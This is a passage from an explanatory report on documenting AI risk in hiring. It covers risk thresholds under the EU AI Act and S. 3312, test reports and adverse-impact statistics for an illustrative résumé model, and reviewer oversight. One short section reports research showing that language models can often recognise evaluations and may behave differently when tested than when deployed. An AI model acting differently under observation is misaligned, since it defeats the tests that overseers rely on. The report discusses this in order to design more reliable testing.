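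The wording doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, since vendors of hiring systems generally assess their own conformity, and an authority or court may judge again later. All of them have little guidance. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, notes that the act gives no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds no general scientific consensus on acceptable error rates, and describes existing software testing standards as stronger on procedure than on acceptable performance. The draft European risk standard leaves the criteria to providers. It has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but the sample published by iTeh Standards specifies no acceptable levels.

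Scholars disagree about what standard should define acceptable risk, as well as who should apply it. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) criticised the European Commission's original draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from medical device law, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers ignore economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Companies still weighed costs, but the rule gave them a reason to leave that reasoning out of the risk file, and some consultants advised them to put their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document.

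Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and their effect on the system's usefulness. They suggested a British standard, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a company may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. They also wanted regulators and affected groups to help make this judgement, because companies have an interest in resolving doubts cheaply and standards bodies have little experience of human rights.

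Legislators adopted only part of this. The European Parliament had proposed that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final article drops "reasonably" and replaces "possible" with "technically feasible". Only recital 65 still mentions involving experts and outside stakeholders, and it also calls on providers to document and explain their choices.

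Teichmann nevertheless reads the final text as an ALARP rule. This is sensible policy, but it stretches the wording, since "technically feasible" refers to what engineers can do rather than what it costs. Article 9(4) supports the reading better because it refers to an "appropriate balance" in implementing the requirements. Teichmann also argues that the standard rises over time. A bias that nobody yet knows how to remove may be acceptable, but not once a method for removing it becomes established.

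Gasiola and colleagues instead treat the judgement as a balance between the expected harm, the benefits of the system's purpose and the costs of regulation. They put severity first, so a grave enough interference with a right can be unacceptable however unlikely it is. They are also more worried than Teichmann about leaving the method to providers, and note that the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk.

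Until a court settles the question, the vendor's safest course is to make every inexpensive fix that reduces risk and to openly explain its decisions about expensive ones. For example, recruiters need almost 1,700 hours to read every application properly. If that prevented 20 wrongful rejections, each would take about 83 hours of reading to prevent. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate when someone's job is at stake, but if the file contains the calculation, an authority can assess it.

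### Thresholds for the most powerful models

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models face separate rules on thresholds, which concern catastrophes rather than unfair rejections. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter normally defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The company also allows a safety margin and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

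California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies choose their own thresholds, but the legislature defined the harm as a single incident in which the model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

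Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. One of the policy's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. The threshold doesn't specify an error rate, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic also sets the policy, so it can change what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Version 3.0 loosened an earlier promise to hold back models whose safeguards weren't ready, and it separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

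Verbal thresholds suit dangers that nobody can measure by counting, since no developer can observe 2,995 attempts to build a weapon. An employer that makes 20,000 decisions a year can measure its risk by counting, so it would have little reason to copy the frontier developers' verbal thresholds. SB 53 does improve on S. 3312 in openness, because the framework is public and outsiders can notice when a company moves a threshold.

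### Lax limits, false precision and rights

One objection to letting companies choose their own tolerances is that they will choose lax ones, which also take less testing to verify. With a limit of 1 in 10, the employer could wrongly reject 2,000 people a year and would need only 29 test cases to show that it was within its limit. Competition also encourages lax limits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, which they attribute to its rivalry with OpenAI.

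Writing the limit down helps a little, because few managers would want to defend 2,000 wrongful rejections in court. Comparing it with existing practice helps more. NIST notes that systems meant to replace human work need some human baseline, though it warns that this is difficult to standardise. If recruiters working without the model wrongly reject 1 applicant in 50, a limit of 1 in 10 would allow five times as many wrongful rejections, and the employer would have to justify the increase. But recruiters can be careless too, so matching their error rate doesn't show that the limit is acceptable.

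A better answer is for a public body to set the maximum risk tolerance for the worst harms and let companies choose stricter limits. Section 204 of S. 3312 came close. It would have allowed federal agencies to describe acceptable performance for each sector in their plans for overseeing high-impact AI. But it didn't require them to do so, and the bill didn't tie a deployer's risk tolerance to those descriptions.

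Critics can also object that the numbers are spurious. A limit of 1 in 1,000 looks like a scientific finding, but somebody chose it, perhaps because it was round. The estimate compared with it may rest on unrepresentative cases and doubtful labels. This is a good reason to distrust risk scores with decimal places and to ask for the assumptions behind any estimate, but it's a weaker argument against stating a limit. The employer can find out that it has broken a limit of 1 in 1,000, whereas almost any result is compatible with a promise to keep the risk "low". The limit also determines how much testing to pay for, which was the purpose of the methodology.

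Some legal scholars raise an objection that is harder to answer. They doubt that anyone can measure the value of a fundamental right, and a limit of 20 wrongful rejections a year can look like permission to violate 20 people's rights. Gasiola and colleagues reply that a company can rank interferences by severity without putting a price on them, much as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another. Courts sometimes also set a sum of money. In one case the European Commission had to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country, though compensating someone after a violation is different from permitting it beforehand.

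An employer can use a ranking to decide which harms to treat first, but not how many it may leave untreated. To decide that, it should separate errors it knows about from errors it hasn't found. If it discovers that the model marks people down for gaps caused by disability, it can't use its tolerance to justify leaving the problem, because the law permits no amount of discrimination, so the limit for known violations should be zero. But no finite test can demonstrate a rate of zero, because the number of cases the formula requires grows without limit as p approaches zero. The file can therefore contain both a rule that the employer fixes any discrimination it finds, whatever the rate, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 that determines how many cases it has to test.

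## Documenting tests and their results

The employer in the example accepts at most 1 wrongful rejection in 1,000 applications. Finding out whether the résumé model stays within that limit requires a test, and an outsider can check the result only from a good record of it. The record has to identify the model's version, the data, the method and the pass mark, and give the result with its uncertainty, all of which are missing from an entry such as "Tested for bias, no issues found".

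### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

American bills and standards group the checks on an AI system under the abbreviation TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, distinguishes these four terms, which people often use interchangeably. Evaluation, the broadest term, covers any documented way of determining how far a system meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, which measures a defined characteristic by a repeatable procedure. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification, and validation establishes whether it meets the needs of a particular use.

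For the résumé model, the four might look like this:

- Evaluation: the employer compares three vendors' products, using test results and interviews with recruiters.
- Testing: the vendor runs 3,000 applications through the model and counts the wrongful rejections.
- Verification: the specification requires the parser to keep each job together with its dates, and an engineer checks that it does so for two-column résumés.
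- Validation: the employer checks whether the model finds people who can do its office jobs when recruiters read only the top of the ranking.

A model can pass verification and fail validation. If the specification is to predict whom past recruiters would have interviewed, a model that copies their reluctance to interview people with employment gaps meets it well. NIST notes that validation requires knowledge of the use and the user, so the vendor needs the employer's help to validate the model, though not to verify it.

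The EU AI Act uses "validation" differently. Under the Act, "validation data" is for evaluating and tuning a model during development, while "testing data" is for an independent evaluation before sale. Results on validation data tend to overstate the model's performance, because the developer has tuned the model to do well on that data. A customer who reads that a vendor "validated" its model on 10,000 résumés should ask which meaning the vendor intended.

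### The six elements in S. 3312

The U.S. Senate committee's text of S. 3312 defines TEVV by six elements. The résumé model entries are illustrative, and the European provisions are only the nearest equivalents.

| Element in S. 3312 | Entry for the résumé model | Nearest provision in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications of realistic performance | At most 1 wrongful rejection in 1,000 applications, with recruiters stopping where they normally stop | Article 9(8) |
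| Test methods and metrics, including for robustness and resilience | How the vendor counts wrongful rejections; scores for the same résumé in several layouts | Article 15; Annex IV, point 2(g) |
| Data quality standards for training and testing | Who labelled the applications; which kinds of applicant are missing | Article 10 |
| Validation, integration into live systems, automated testing and legal compliance | Trial in the employer's recruitment software; automatic checks after each change; link to the legal register | Articles 9(6) and 17(1)(d) |
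| Tools for monitoring, tracking incidents and detecting emergent properties | Monthly comparison of scores; error log; search for behaviour that nobody designed | Articles 12 and 72 |
| Redress and response | How a rejected applicant can get a second reading | Articles 85 and 86, in part |

The specifications must be "open, transparent, testable, and verifiable" and describe realistic operation. The realism requirement would rule out a test in which recruiters read the whole list, since they don't do that at work. The bill limited openness by letting companies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information from their reports.

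The definition of testing includes redress, which can produce evidence that no test does. When a recruiter rereads a rejected application and finds that the parser lost half of it, the employer can add the error to the log. The definition covers much more than a test before launch, so a company that files only one set of scores has completed perhaps two of the six elements.

The bill expressly required a "documented TEVV process" only for critical-impact systems. For high-impact systems such as the résumé model, the four items in part (C) of the contents list covered how the deployer measured, but none required it to report the results. An employer could have described its methods accurately and omitted that its model failed every test.

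Organisations with critical-impact systems would have had to disclose a little more, updating their assessments at least every two years and including, where practicable, aggregate results of any significant deviation from expected performance. The Secretary of Commerce would also have issued TEVV standards for these systems, "stated in objective terms". The high-impact list would be a better template with the six-part definition and an item for results added.

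### European rules on testing and accuracy

European law requires providers to document the test results themselves. Under the amended AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, a provider tests a high-risk system to find the most suitable risk-management measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. The provider must test before sale and, as appropriate, during development, and may also test in real-world conditions under a separate article.

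The "probabilistic thresholds" that Article 9(8) requires are limits on how often something may go wrong, such as 1 in 1,000. Setting them and the metrics before testing matters because almost any model looks good on some measure, and a vendor can usually find that measure if it chooses after seeing the results. The vendor should be able to prove that it set them first, for instance by sending the test plan to the employer before the first run, so that a dated copy exists outside the company.

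Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. For the résumé model, accuracy concerns whether good applicants rank high. A robust model gives a résumé the same score after the applicant changes the layout. Cybersecurity includes resistance to inputs designed to make the model err, such as hidden text. The act sets no minimum for any of these and requires the European Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The provider must declare the system's accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use.

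The same article requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce feedback loops as far as possible. For example, if the vendor let the model learn continuously from recruiters' choices, it would never receive evidence about the good applicants it ranked low, because recruiters interview only people it ranked high. Its wrong rankings would therefore appear correct.

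Under point 2(g) of Annex IV, the technical file must describe the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts". It must also include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". A vendor that ran a test four times therefore may not file only the run that passed, and whoever signs a report has a personal reason to read it.

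Under point 4, the provider explains why its metrics suit the system. Providers will probably put less work into this explanation than it deserves. Plain accuracy, for example, is a poor metric for hiring, because if 1 applicant in 50 should get an interview, a model that rejects everybody is 98% accurate. An error rate also depends on its denominator. If a model wrongly rejects 6 of 3,000 applicants, its error rate is 1 in 500. But if only 900 of the 3,000 should have been interviewed, the error rate among those 900 is 1 in 150. The provider may report either figure, as long as it explains which one it used.

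The test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Testing for discrimination may require sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. The AI Act allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and with safeguards. The July 2026 amendments moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The file should record why the provider needed the data, because collecting them without good reason may break data protection law, even if the provider was trying to comply with the act.

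### NIST's drafts in 2026

Neither S. 3312 nor the AI Act explains how to run a test. NIST is preparing several documents that could help, but none is a finished standard for TEVV.

The outline that defines the four terms dates from 2025, and NIST took comments on it until September 12 of that year. NIST intends to turn it into a full draft and submit that to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standardisation. The outline describes a general framework without specific methods, because the field is changing too fast to settle on them. The project's page, which NIST updated on July 30, 2026, still listed only an outline for TEVV.

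A companion project on documentation has moved faster. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (September 2025) invited advice on how to include descriptions of TEVV in templates for datasets and models. A full public draft followed in July 2026, with comments open until September 16.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published on August 7, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The system goes through a series of "events" that, together with "tools", produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Comments closed on October 6. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) recommends the framework as a useful change of perspective for managers who rely on checklists. It is less useful to a regulator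 because each organisation sets its own objectives, so two vendors could follow the method and produce results that nobody can compare.

Other NIST work covers narrower subjects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on automated tests of language models, open for comment until March 31, 2026, and acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, another NIST publication recommends generalised linear mixed models for analysing test results. These statistical models can separate differences between AI systems from differences between test questions and, if specified correctly, can estimate uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods. A vendor that made many test résumés from a few templates could use one to account for the similarity between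 those that share a template.

A company can't yet cite a NIST standard to show that its testing was adequate, but it can adopt NIST's vocabulary, which would at least stop a vendor from presenting verification as validation.

### A test report for the résumé model

Suppose the vendor tests a new version of its model on the employer's applications before release. The report might look like this (all details are illustrative).

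| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Résumé model 4.0 with parser 2.3, built on the June 2026 version of the supplier's language model |
| Limit | 1 wrongful rejection in 1,000 applications |
| Plan | Signed October 5, 2026, before the first run. The model passes only if it makes no wrongful rejections in 3,000 cases |
| Test data | Random sample of 3,000 applications that the employer received from July to September 2026. No applicant appears in the vendor's training data |
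| Method | Two recruiters rated each application without seeing the score. A panel examined every applicant whom they would have interviewed and the model would not, and counted those who lost out through an error by the model |
| Result | 6 wrongful rejections, or 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| 95% interval | About 0.07% to 0.44% |
| Conclusion | Failed. Version 4.0 may not rank applicants |
| Pass rates by ethnic group | Group A: 300 of 1,000. Group B: 50 of 200. Ratio 0.83, with a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 1.08. Inconclusive |
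| Weaknesses | One summer's applications; ethnic group known only for applicants who answered a voluntary question |
| Departures from the plan | None |
| Attachments | Test log; each disagreement the panel examined, with its reason; the six errors and their causes |
| Signatures | Head of data science; quality manager, who does not report to the head of data science. November 9, 2026 |

The model's error rate was twice the limit. At that rate, the employer would wrongly reject about 40 people a year, when its limit allows 20. The interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the true rate were 0.07%, only about 1 test in 40 would produce six or more errors. If it were 0.44%, six or fewer would be equally rare. For 20,000 applications a year, that range means about 15 to 87 wrongful rejections.

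The test hasn't proved that the model exceeds the limit of 0.1%, because the limit lies within the interval. A model exactly at the limit would make six or more errors in about 8% of such tests. The model still fails, because the vendor has to show that it meets the limit and agreed in advance that a single error would count as failure. The plan would have no purpose if the vendor could reinterpret it after an unwelcome result.

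The number six also depends on the panel's judgement. Recruiters and models often disagree about who deserves an interview, and the panel counted only disagreements that it traced to an error, such as a garbled work history. A panel of the vendor's own staff could reduce the count by calling more cases reasonable differences of opinion. The report therefore attaches every disagreement so a reviewer can re-judge a sample.

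After correcting the causes of the six errors, the vendor needs new applications for the next test. Its engineers have studied those errors, and a model that handles those six people correctly may still fail others like them. Reusing the 3,000 cases would turn them from testing data into validation data under the EU's definitions.

The report is more expensive to produce than its length suggests. Two recruiters spending five minutes each on every application need 500 hours in total. An employer or vendor that wants to save money will first consider dropping the second recruiter, but that would remove the only check on whether the labels are reliable.

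### What a ratio of 0.83 can prove

American employers commonly judge pass rates by the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978. Under the rule, a group's pass rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the example, an application passes if it ranks high enough for a recruiter to read it. Group B passes at 25% and group A at 30%, a ratio of 0.83, so the model satisfies the rule.

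It does so by a margin of two people. With 48 passes in group B instead of 50, the ratio would be exactly 0.80, and with 47 the model would fail. The usual way to express this uncertainty is to calculate the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm from the pass rates and the numbers who passed:

√((1 − 0.30)/300 + (1 − 0.25)/50) ≈ 0.132

Multiplying the standard error of the log ratio by 1.96 gives 0.258 for a 95% interval. Dividing and multiplying 0.83 by e^0.258, which is about 1.29, gives a range of 0.64 to 1.08. The data are therefore consistent with a model that passes group B at less than two-thirds of group A's rate, and with one that slightly favours group B. If the true ratio were 0.70, a clear failure, a test of this size would produce a passing figure about one time in six.

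| Applicants in groups A and B | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 200 | 0.83 | 0.64 to 1.08 |
| 10,000 and 2,000 | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| 40,000 and 8,000 | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.87 |

With ten times the data and the same pass rates, the interval would still extend below 0.80, so the vendor still couldn't say with confidence that the model meets the rule. The interval would also no longer include 1, so chance alone would be a poor explanation for the difference between the groups. The lower end would reach 0.80 only with about forty times the data, or 48,000 applicants, which is more than the employer sees in two years. The vendor might reach that number by pooling data from clients with similar applicants. Adding people from group A alone would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 passes in group B.

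It would be more honest for a vendor to describe the original result as "inconclusive" than as "no statistically significant difference between groups". The second description would be true but would mislead most readers, because a small test can miss a large difference. The guidelines allow for this problem. Smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers.

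The rule also compares only pass rates, not whether the right people pass. A model could pass 30% of each group and still make most of its wrongful rejections in one of them. The test in the example can't show whether errors are concentrated in one group either, because if they were spread evenly, the 200 people in group B would account for less than one of the six errors.

The rule's official standing is also in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the guidelines, according to the National Law Review. Final action is projected for November 2026, and the change would take effect in January 2027. The commission has said this would not change how other agencies apply them. By October,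 the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Employers should keep recording pass rates by group whatever happens to the guidelines, since Title VII remains in force and the legal opinion doesn't bind courts. The European duty to document discriminatory impacts doesn't depend on the four-fifths rule. Without the rule, employers would lose a convenient threshold, but they may be better off reporting the interval instead.

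### Whether the test measures what the job requires

A test can give a precise result and still measure the wrong thing. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes that the Civil Rights Act applies the same question to every screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Researchers call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

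The résumé model has the problem in both its training and its test. Its score is supposed to measure suitability for a job, but the vendor trained the model to predict recruiters' decisions and tested it by comparing its scores with the ratings of two other recruiters. If recruiters generally overvalue famous universities, the model will too, and it will pass because the test shares the mistake.

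Tests of language models have similar weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for comparing models. It warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if the task is only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a vendor might cite the high score of its supplier's model on a reasoning benchmark as evidence that the résumé model is sound. The benchmark contains no résumés, so the score belongs in the description of the component rather than in the test results.

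Two checks from the social sciences can help, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to AI. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same quality agree. For office jobs, applicants with high scores should also tend to do well on work samples that assessors mark without seeing the score. Discriminant validity means that a measure is distinct from measures of other qualities. If scores correlate more strongly with résumé length than with work-sample results, the model is probably rewarding long résumés.

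Neither check is cheap, and the employer can run the first only if it also gives work samples to some applicants with low scores. Otherwise it learns nothing about the people the model ranked low. It could start with a small random sample of them. Even 100 would give the employer evidence of how well low-scoring applicants do on the work samples, which 3,000 comparisons with recruiters' opinions can't provide, though the margin of error would be wide.

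### Additional problems with language models

Older scoring models usually gave the same résumé the same score every time. A large language model can give different scores on different runs because it often chooses its words partly at random. Even without this randomness, a hosted model's scores may vary slightly because the provider's computers process requests in changing groups and round the numbers differently. These differences can decide whether a recruiter reads the résumé of an applicant near the cutoff.

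The vendor should run at least some applications several times and report how often the outcome changes. Five scores for one person still count as one case. The test must also match live use. If the vendor averages five scores in the test but the employer's system requests only one, the test will make the model look steadier than it is.

An unannounced update by the supplier can make a test report obsolete and the description of the system false. NIST's outline describes evaluation results as tied to a point in time, because systems and their surroundings change. If the supplier doesn't let customers stay on one version, the vendor can keep a set of résumés with known scores and rescore them regularly. If many scores shift at once, something has changed, and the vendor can no longer rely on the old report.

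Some test questions may already have been in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A model trained on a question and its answer may have memorized the answer, in which case its score overstates its ability. The vendor in the example doesn't know what data its supplier's model was trained on, so public collections of résumés are a poor choice for testing. Private applications submitted after the training period are safer. The vendor should search for repeated people as well as repeated files, because someone who applied to this employer in August may have sent a nearly identical résumé to another client in May.

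The newest of these problems is that some models can recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. The best models told the two apart far better than chance, though not as well as people did. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use, so the result may not show how it behaves once deployed.

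The danger that a model will recognize a test and behave differently is greater for a chatbot or an agent than for a model that scores résumés one at a time, because good test résumés look the same as live applications. The danger also grows when test cases look artificial. A common fairness test submits two identical résumés under different names, and a language model that receives both together might well guess the purpose. The vendor can send them days apart among ordinary applications, with the same instructions as in live use. It should also compare test results with results from live use and explain why if the model does much better in tests.

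### Faults to look for in a test report

A reviewer who can't rerun the tests can still find many faults by comparing the report with the plan, the log and the description of the system:

- The vendor chose the metric after seeing the results. Suppose it calculates 20 fairness measures, and an unfair model has a 5% chance of passing each one by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one looks good is 64%. A report with an unusual metric and no dated plan deserves suspicion.
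- Difficult cases have disappeared. If the parser failed on 100 of 3,000 résumés and the vendor calculated its error rate from the other 2,900, it removed the applicants most likely to suffer an error. The numbers of cases selected, tested and reported should match, or the report should explain the difference.
- The vendor tested something other than what it sells. It may have tested the scoring model on clean text without the parser, or tested version 3.9 and released 4.0.
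- The report gives percentages without counts. "Group B passes at 83% of group A's rate" could describe 8,000 people or 12.
- The log contains runs that have no report. There may be an innocent reason, such as a computer crash, but the vendor should have written it down at the time.
- The limitations would fit any AI system. "Results may vary in practice" tells the employer nothing, whereas "we tested no applications from recent graduates" tells it not to use the model for graduate recruitment until someone has.

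A report with no failures is also worth checking, especially if the vendor has filed several in a row. The model may be very good, or the tests may be too easy. A reviewer can find out by asking which version last failed and what problem the test revealed.

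## Documenting how risks are reduced and monitored

Version 4.0 of the résumé model wrongly rejected 1 applicant in 500 in its test, twice the employer's limit. It can't rank applicants on its own, so the vendor and the employer have to reduce the risk or not use the model. If they keep it, they need to record in the file what they did about each risk, who is responsible, and how they would notice if a measure stopped working.

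### Priorities, responses and resources

Part (D) of the list in S. 3312 starts with how the deployer ranks risks and responds to them. Under NIST's framework, a company can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. Transferring a risk needs care when the harm falls on someone else. If the vendor agrees to pay any damages, the employer has passed on its legal costs, but a wrongly rejected applicant still has no job. The register shouldn't count that risk as treated.

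The deployer would also have described what input it took from other deployers. For the employer, those deployers are probably companies that use the same model and may have found the same faults. The U.S. Senate committee did not include applicants as a source of input, though their complaints can be just as useful.

The bill doesn't define the "risk resources" that a deployer has to describe. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a code for general-purpose models that offers a usable list: staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. The code also separates four responsibilities, which a hiring department could assign like this:

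- Oversight: the chief operating officer.
- Ownership of the risk: the head of recruitment.
- Support and monitoring: the recruitment operations manager.
- Assurance, meaning an independent check on the other three: an internal auditor.

A small employer may have to give one person two of these roles, but the owner of a risk shouldn't also provide the assurance.

### The order of measures in EU law

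S. 3312 let deployers choose any response. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, sets out three kinds of measure for providers:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add mitigation and controls for risks that the provider can't eliminate.
3. Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

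Without this order, many providers would start with a warning in the manual, because it costs less than a new model. The provider must also consider how much knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have. The vendor sells to recruiters, so it can't rely on them to interpret a statistical warning.

Suppose all six errors in the test involved employment gaps. In four cases the model marked the applicant down for a real gap, and in two the parser lost a job and created a false gap. The vendor plans to withhold employment dates from the model in version 4.1, but the employer wants to start hiring before then, so it appoints a reviewer to reread rejections that involve a gap. The record might look like this (all details are illustrative).

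| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Wrongful rejection of applicants with a real or false employment gap |
| Rate before treatment | 1 in 500, or 40 a year |
| Design | Version 4.1 won't receive employment dates. Due March 31, 2027, from the vendor's head of data science |
| Control | A reviewer rereads every rejection with a gap before the employer sends it, about 2,400 a year |
| Information and training | Warning in the vendor's instructions; half a day's training for the reviewer |
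| Resources | 217 hours a year, including 17 for testing the reviewer; authority to put applicants back on the list |
| Expected effect | The reviewer catches 80% of the errors |
| Residual risk | 1 in 2,500, or 8 a year, against a limit of 20 |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Accepted by | Chief operating officer, December 1, 2026. Expires March 31, 2027 |

The reviewer would prevent 32 wrongful rejections a year, with about seven hours of work for each. That is much less than the 83 hours each took in the earlier example, in which recruiters read every application.

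The arrangement is defensible only temporarily. Once the European duties apply, the vendor would struggle to explain why it relied on a reviewer when it could have fixed the design. Discrimination law already applies, so if the employer knows that the model marks people down for gaps caused by disability, staying within its own limit is no defence. Its lawyers may tell it to wait for version 4.1. All eight remaining errors could fall on the 400 applicants with gaps caused by illness, or 1 in 50, so the employer also has to check its separate limit for that group.

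### Testing the reviewer

The residual risk in the record depends on the reviewer catching 80% of the 40 errors, which would leave 8 and reduce the error rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500. But nobody has shown yet that the reviewer catches 80%, or that all the errors are in the pile the reviewer reads.

Six errors are weak evidence about the model's errors overall. Even if all six involved gaps, up to 39% of the model's errors could plausibly have other causes. At 39%, the reviewer would never see about 16 of the 40 errors and would miss another 5, leaving about 21 a year, just over the limit. The chief operating officer should know this before signing.

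The employer can measure the catch rate by planting errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses this method on an AI reviewer that checks financial briefs. Each brief contains either no error or one deliberate error, such as transposed digits, so the researchers know what the reviewer should find. The results don't carry over to people, but the employer can use the same method to test human reviewers. It could take the résumés of successful staff who consent, add an employment gap or an awkward layout, and include those that the model ranks low among the résumés being reviewed.

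If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. The model's error rate is also uncertain, since the test results were consistent with up to 87 wrongful rejections a year. The table shows how many wrongful rejections remain after review.

| Reviewer catches | If the model makes 40 errors a year | If it makes 87 |
|---|---|---|
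| 80% | 8 | 17 |
| 67% | 13 | 29 |
| 50% | 20 | 44 |

If the model's error rate matches the best estimate, the employer has a comfortable margin, because the reviewer could miss half the errors before the employer reached its limit. If the error rate is at the upper end of the estimated range, the reviewer would need to catch at least 77% of the errors.

One good result doesn't show that human review will keep working, since the reviewer may tire or start to defer to the model. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated AI. Without AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates, but when the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time in some conditions.

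A more accurate model can make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which experienced recruiters who received higher-quality AI did worse than inexperienced ones, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". A catch rate measured with version 4.0 may therefore not hold for a more accurate version. Reviewers don't always defer to AI, though. In another study the paper summarises, recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

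Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so a company could formally comply even if its overseers catch almost none.

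*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, calls human review weak evidence unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. It recommends comparing reviewers with a blind baseline and recording their decision times, correction rates and the severity of errors. It also suggests checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others.

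If the pile contains only applicants the model ranked low, the reviewer can infer their ranking even when the score is hidden. The employer can mix in some applications that the model ranked high, so that the reviewer has to judge each one. It should also keep planting errors after the first test. Only about 1 in 60 applications in the pile contains a real error, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. With 200 planted errors a year, about 1 in 11 applications would contain one, which may keep the reviewer more alert.

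The employer could also improve how it selects decisions for human review. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of decisions that the paper's method rated most biased uncovered 55% of the harmed candidates. Reviewing a random 5% uncovered only 6%, as did selecting by group membership. The result may not carry over to other models, but it suggests that a fairly crude criterion such as "has an employment gap" could miss many harmed candidates. The vendor could rescore each résumé with the gap closed, and the reviewer could start with those whose rank rises most.

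The record should also state what the reviewer should look for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, starts with the goals and risks of the underlying task. In its hiring example, the risk is that the system judges applicants to be less suitable than they are. Naming this risk guides a reviewer much better than an instruction to "check the AI's output".

### The monitoring plan

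Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The provider writes a monitoring plan and includes it in the technical file, as point 9 of Annex IV requires. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems, such as a chatbot that applicants use to write their résumés.

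The European Commission's template for the monitoring plan was originally going to be binding. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made it voluntary so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. The drawback is that an employer with five vendors may receive five different requests for data.

The vendor needs that data because it doesn't see what recruiters do with the scores. Deployers must use the provider's instructions to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the only instruction is "monitor performance regularly", the employer will probably send nothing useful. A table like this one would be better (the figures are illustrative).

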